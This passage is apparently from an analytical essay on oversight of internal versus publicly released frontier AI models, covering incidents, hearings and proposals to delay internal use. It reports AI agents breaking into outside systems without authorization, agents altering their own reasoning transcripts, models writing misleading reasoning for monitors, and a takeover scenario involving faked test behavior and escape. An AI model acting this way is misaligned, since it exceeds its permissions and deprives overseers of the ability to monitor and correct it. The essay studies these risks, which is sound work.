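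Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, was planning legislation to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. A company would have to pay for damage whether or not it had released the model responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous system. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, where agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

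The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law. It wants a court order barring the company and its agents from using other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

Anthropic paused work in some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

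A visible failure can therefore draw attention to unreleased models, even though the public can't see them. It is less clear how much of the change the failure caused. OpenAI said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The company had separately found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, which it would have had to respond to anyway.

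Some outside scrutiny of internal systems had begun before the incident. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and published the results in March. Afterward, METR and Redwood Research investigated the behavior of OpenAI's agents following the incident. One employee from each group then spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in October they reported several new vulnerabilities.

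METR also kept testing models before release, and published a summary for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It could afford to do this alongside more work on internal models partly because its budget was growing. On August 14, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for work that includes investigating incidents. Most of that period came before OpenAI's disclosure, so the money can't have been only a response to it.

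Congress also considered both subjects. Senators heard about the Mexican water utility and the attack on Hugging Face at the same hearing. Hearings and bills are only a rough measure of attention, and we would need counts of news stories or searches to tell whether interest in released models fell.

### Incidents that stay inside a company

The public knows about the July attack largely because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's own security alert on July 19. Outsiders might never have learned of Anthropic's incidents if the company hadn't searched its records and published the results. Two of the three affected organizations hadn't noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic couldn't at first reach the third.

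Other incidents appear to have gone unreported. CNAS (2026), a think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Kahn reports that since July, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more cases in which agents under test took unauthorized action on the internet, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers don't know the true number of incidents. Reporting deadlines help only if the company notices the incident.

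Companies can also miss incidents even when they search for them. Investigators in the Hugging Face case used AI tools to review the agents' records, and Chan called those tools "super, super unreliable." His colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to modify their own reasoning transcripts, which are the main evidence such tools examine.

Outsiders have little power to check what a company reports. The experts Arnold and Llerena argued in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

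Outsiders usually hear of an internal failure only if the model reaches someone else's systems, so the known incidents are mostly break-ins. They can't show whether internal models fail more often than released ones. If a model tampered with the training of its successor, the danger that most worries Stix and colleagues, there would be no outside victim to report it.

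## The dispute over keeping the strongest models internal

Oversight of released models could reduce scrutiny of stronger ones even if it takes up none of the examiners' time. Suppose a new rule requires more tests before release but doesn't restrict internal use. A company might then release its next model later, or never, while its staff keep using it. Academics, journalists and customers would have only the previous model to examine. This would count as crowding out, because more people would have examined the stronger model without the rule.

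A rule for deployed models reduces scrutiny of a stronger model only if it delays that model's release, the company keeps using the model during the delay, and outsiders learn less about it as a result.

### Whether rules delay releases

The most extensive data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI report on 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and attributes nine to other causes, such as limited computing power or missing language support.

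Rules can therefore delay releases, but most of these delays had little to do with safety testing. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. The report found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models were only ten months old and not yet enforceable. Delays became rarer over time, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026.

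These delays didn't hide the strongest models from outsiders either. Americans already had access, and so did some Europeans. When Claude 3 Opus was the top-ranked model, people in the EU waited 71 days for the web app, but developers there could use the model from the start. The study also used American release dates as its baseline, so it couldn't detect a rule that delayed release everywhere at once, which would do the most to keep a model from outsiders.

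US officials have delayed access more directly. Apart from the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers at first. According to press reports quoted in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, the government would approve those customers case by case.

### Whether models stay internal for longer

The published intervals between internal use and release are too few to establish a trend, and they are measured from different events. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, about seven months before release, and kept o1 secret for ten months. It adds that companies later began releasing models fairly quickly after training and testing them, largely because of competition.

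Mythos Preview is a possible exception. Anthropic's staff began using it in February 2026, and the public still didn't have access four months later. But by June 12 Anthropic had released Fable, which Patel treats as the public counterpart of Mythos. If Fable counts as the release, the interval was less than 108 days, about half as long as GPT-4's.

Anthropic has now told the public about a strong model, Model 2, that it plans to keep internal. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, discusses the model. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers. The commentary suggests that Anthropic might be keeping Model 2 internal because it is highly specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors.

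Only some of these reasons would make oversight the cause. Lighter release rules wouldn't have made Model 2 public if Anthropic built it for its own researchers, and they might not have done so if Anthropic wanted to keep a research tool from competitors. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expected that motive to grow as models became better at research. They noted that OpenAI planned to wait months before releasing a model with gold-medal performance in a leading mathematics competition. Competition can therefore lead companies to keep models internal for longer, as well as to release them sooner.

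Cost is harder to separate from oversight. Patel points out that a model for the public needs extra training in tasks such as designing slides, which the company's researchers don't need help with. That cost would exist even without safety rules. Filters against weapons requests also cost money, and a company might build them because of a law, its own policy or fear of a scandal. Patel also expects companies to worry that the public or the government will turn against them if each release threatens more jobs. In that case, the prospect of oversight could delay a release before any rule exists.

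### Who loses access

*Model access for third parties* ranks the ways outsiders could lose access to the best models by how severe the author expects each to be. The most severe is companies never releasing a model, followed by releasing it late and then by releasing it with restrictive safeguards. The author worries less about governments losing access because they, unlike other outsiders, probably have leverage over the companies.

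Delaying a model's release affects some outsiders more than others. An evaluator with employee-like access, such as METR at Anthropic, can examine the model before release and may get more time to do so if release is delayed. Academics and ordinary users have to wait, but they are the people most likely to try things that neither the company nor its chosen evaluator thought of. METR relied partly on public experience with Opus 4.6 when it judged that model's risk. So a longer delay would probably reduce the variety of scrutiny more than its depth.

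A company can't count on avoiding regulators by keeping a model internal, since the EU's AI Act may cover unreleased models. Andrš (2026) makes the same argument in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

### What employees told Axios

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors.

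An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies that the debate took place.

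Two dozen sources make it unlikely that one unhappy employee invented the debate. But some of them work outside the two companies, and Mills doesn't say how many work at each. Colleagues also repeat what they hear from one another, so the accounts may not be independent. People who talk to a reporter may also be more worried than those who don't. The article is therefore good evidence that the debate exists, but weaker evidence of how many employees want to keep models internal.

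Outsiders can check some of the technical claims better than others. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which supports the claim that the internal models are very powerful. Outsiders have no comparable way to check whether those models are nearly impossible to control, though Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

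In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), another former insider, says under his own name that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. This supports the sources' fear that executives will put profit first, but it doesn't suggest that internal models get too little safety work because of the work done on released ones.

Mills's sources say companies are holding models back because the models are dangerous, not because rules make release expensive. But a company's own standards could keep models internal just as rules could. If OpenAI's new requirements are stricter for release than for internal use, a model that fails the release requirements could stay in use inside the company, where few outsiders can examine it.

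### The case for holding a model back

The best argument for withholding a model is that some people would misuse it. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders a head start, because attackers can use the same model to find security flaws. OpenAI has similarly limited GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber to authorized users. Delaney and Acharya call the period before release an "adaptation buffer," in which security firms could use the strongest models to fix weaknesses before attackers get hold of similar ones.

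The head start for defenders may be shorter than planned, since some people have reportedly used Mythos without authorization. It also helps only the defenders a company selects. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues more broadly that banning uncontrolled AI research would deprive the public of an understanding of AI and the tools to defend against it.

A more serious objection, from Patel, is that a company that doesn't trust its model with the public shouldn't let the model build its successor. He compares this to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it is too dangerous for the park. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarizes the argument as a case for taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

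Whether the comparison works depends on why the model is dangerous. A model that helps anyone who asks with a cyberattack is much safer with 50 vetted researchers than with millions of strangers. Anthropic gave this kind of risk as its reason for restricting Mythos. But vetting staff does little to stop a model that deceives its monitors, the kind Mills's sources describe. If they are right, keeping such a model internal leaves it where it could do the most damage.

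### The AI Futures argument

The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI. Its essay *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying a model's release unless the company also slows development and internal use. The essay appeared about four months after Anthropic began using Mythos internally.

The argument starts from a scenario for AI takeover in which a company uses a model internally to build a stronger one, then releases the stronger one. If the new model lacks the ability or motivation to seize power, the company uses it to build the next, and the cycle repeats. The takeover might happen after a release, but a safety check at release would come too late because the earlier model would already have shaped its successor's goals inside the company.

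The author doubts that a company could simply keep a model capable of takeover away from the public. The model might fake good behavior during tests, outmaneuver the people deciding whether to release it, or escape. Competitive pressure might also lead the company to release it.

According to this account, delaying a model's release also concentrates the strongest AI in a few hands, gives society less time to understand new abilities, and keeps useful tools from safety researchers outside the company. Sharing the model with selected partners would bring only some of the benefits of releasing it.

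Against these costs, the author weighs the danger that people will misuse a released model:

- Over weeks or months, delay probably reduces misuse, although the author thinks the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models is low.
- Over roughly one to five years, the effect is unclear. Defenders gain time, but fewer of them get to use the models and learn what the risks are.
- Over the long term, delay is probably harmful, because the worst threats may come from technologies that later AI invents, and society would be less prepared for them.

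The author concedes that keeping a large gap between internal and public models might be the best protection against misuse in the near and medium term, because defenders would always have better tools. Maintaining the gap would take discipline and cost a lot of money, and any sudden jump in what the public could use would be dangerous.

Someone could accept all of this reasoning and still favor delay if they think an AI-assisted pandemic is more likely than an AI takeover. The long-term benefits of release are uncertain, while a weapon could kill people as soon as next year. The essay partly allows for this by treating biology differently from hacking. Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology, but a model that refuses dangerous biology questions hinders them less than one that refuses dangerous hacking questions.

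The essay also lists rules that have delayed release or might do so, including the AI Act and the California and New York laws. The evidence that these laws delay release is weak. GovAI's report found no clear delay from the AI Act, and a company that has already tested its model may need little extra time to write the report California requires. The essay's examples of voluntary restraint and government intervention are more convincing, though the author notes that the June export controls may have delayed internal use as well as release.

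### Release before research

Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research and development. He argues that the gap between internal and public models makes AI progress less transparent and needlessly intensifies the race between developers. He doesn't think the rule would slow progress enough by itself, but says it would let companies keep their revenue and the United States keep its lead over China. *Beware delaying public deployment* also favors public release before internal use for models nearly or fully able to automate AI research.

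The rule would give companies a strong reason to release models sooner, which is also its main weakness. A company eager to use a new model for research might rush the safeguards, and attackers would have access to the model along with everyone else. Competitors could use it in their own research or train on its output, which is perhaps the biggest downside of release, according to the AI Futures essay.

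Patel partly answers this by allowing companies time to build safeguards and suggesting that public models refuse to do frontier AI research. But outsiders could then learn whether the model lies to customers without seeing how it does the work that worries Patel most, such as training a successor.

Any such rule also has to define research use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve the next generation of models. He regards self-improvement as a spectrum, because companies have used AI for years for tasks such as writing code that filters training data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, likewise asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement.

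### Conditions on internal use

Other proposals would delay internal use without requiring release. The table compares them with Brinton's and Patel's.

| Proposal | Use it would delay | Condition | Does the public get the model first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinton | AI research and development | Public release | Yes |
| Patel | Building a successor | At least 90 days of public release | Yes |
| Amodei, proposed law | Improving future frontier models | 60 to 90 days at first | Not necessarily |
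| Amodei, Anthropic's own commitment | Improving future models | 14 days after training | Not necessarily |
| annawang | Everything except safety testing | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Not necessarily |

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would start the clock when a company files a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. The company couldn't then quietly substitute a different version. An auditor could authorize early use in an emergency, for example if a new model could counter one that was already causing harm.

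Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks even Anthropic's 14-day wait could prevent a runaway loop in which each model immediately starts improving the next. A 60-day wait, starting when staff began using Mythos Preview, would have kept the model out of capability research until April 25, 18 days after its announcement.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. These are medians from a model with very uncertain results. Anthropic has also postponed a training run, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Lifland puts that postponement at six weeks but estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research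 continued.

Amodei would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and let the government block internal use as well as release. Lifland supports both ideas, though he expects disputes over which models are too risky. If the conditions were equally strict for internal use and release, stricter oversight would no longer give companies a reason to keep models internal.

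Outsiders could also learn something about internal models without using them. According to Reece, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have written about sharing each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. If companies did this for unreleased models, outsiders could follow the pace of internal progress, but they couldn't tell from perplexity whether a model deceives its monitors.
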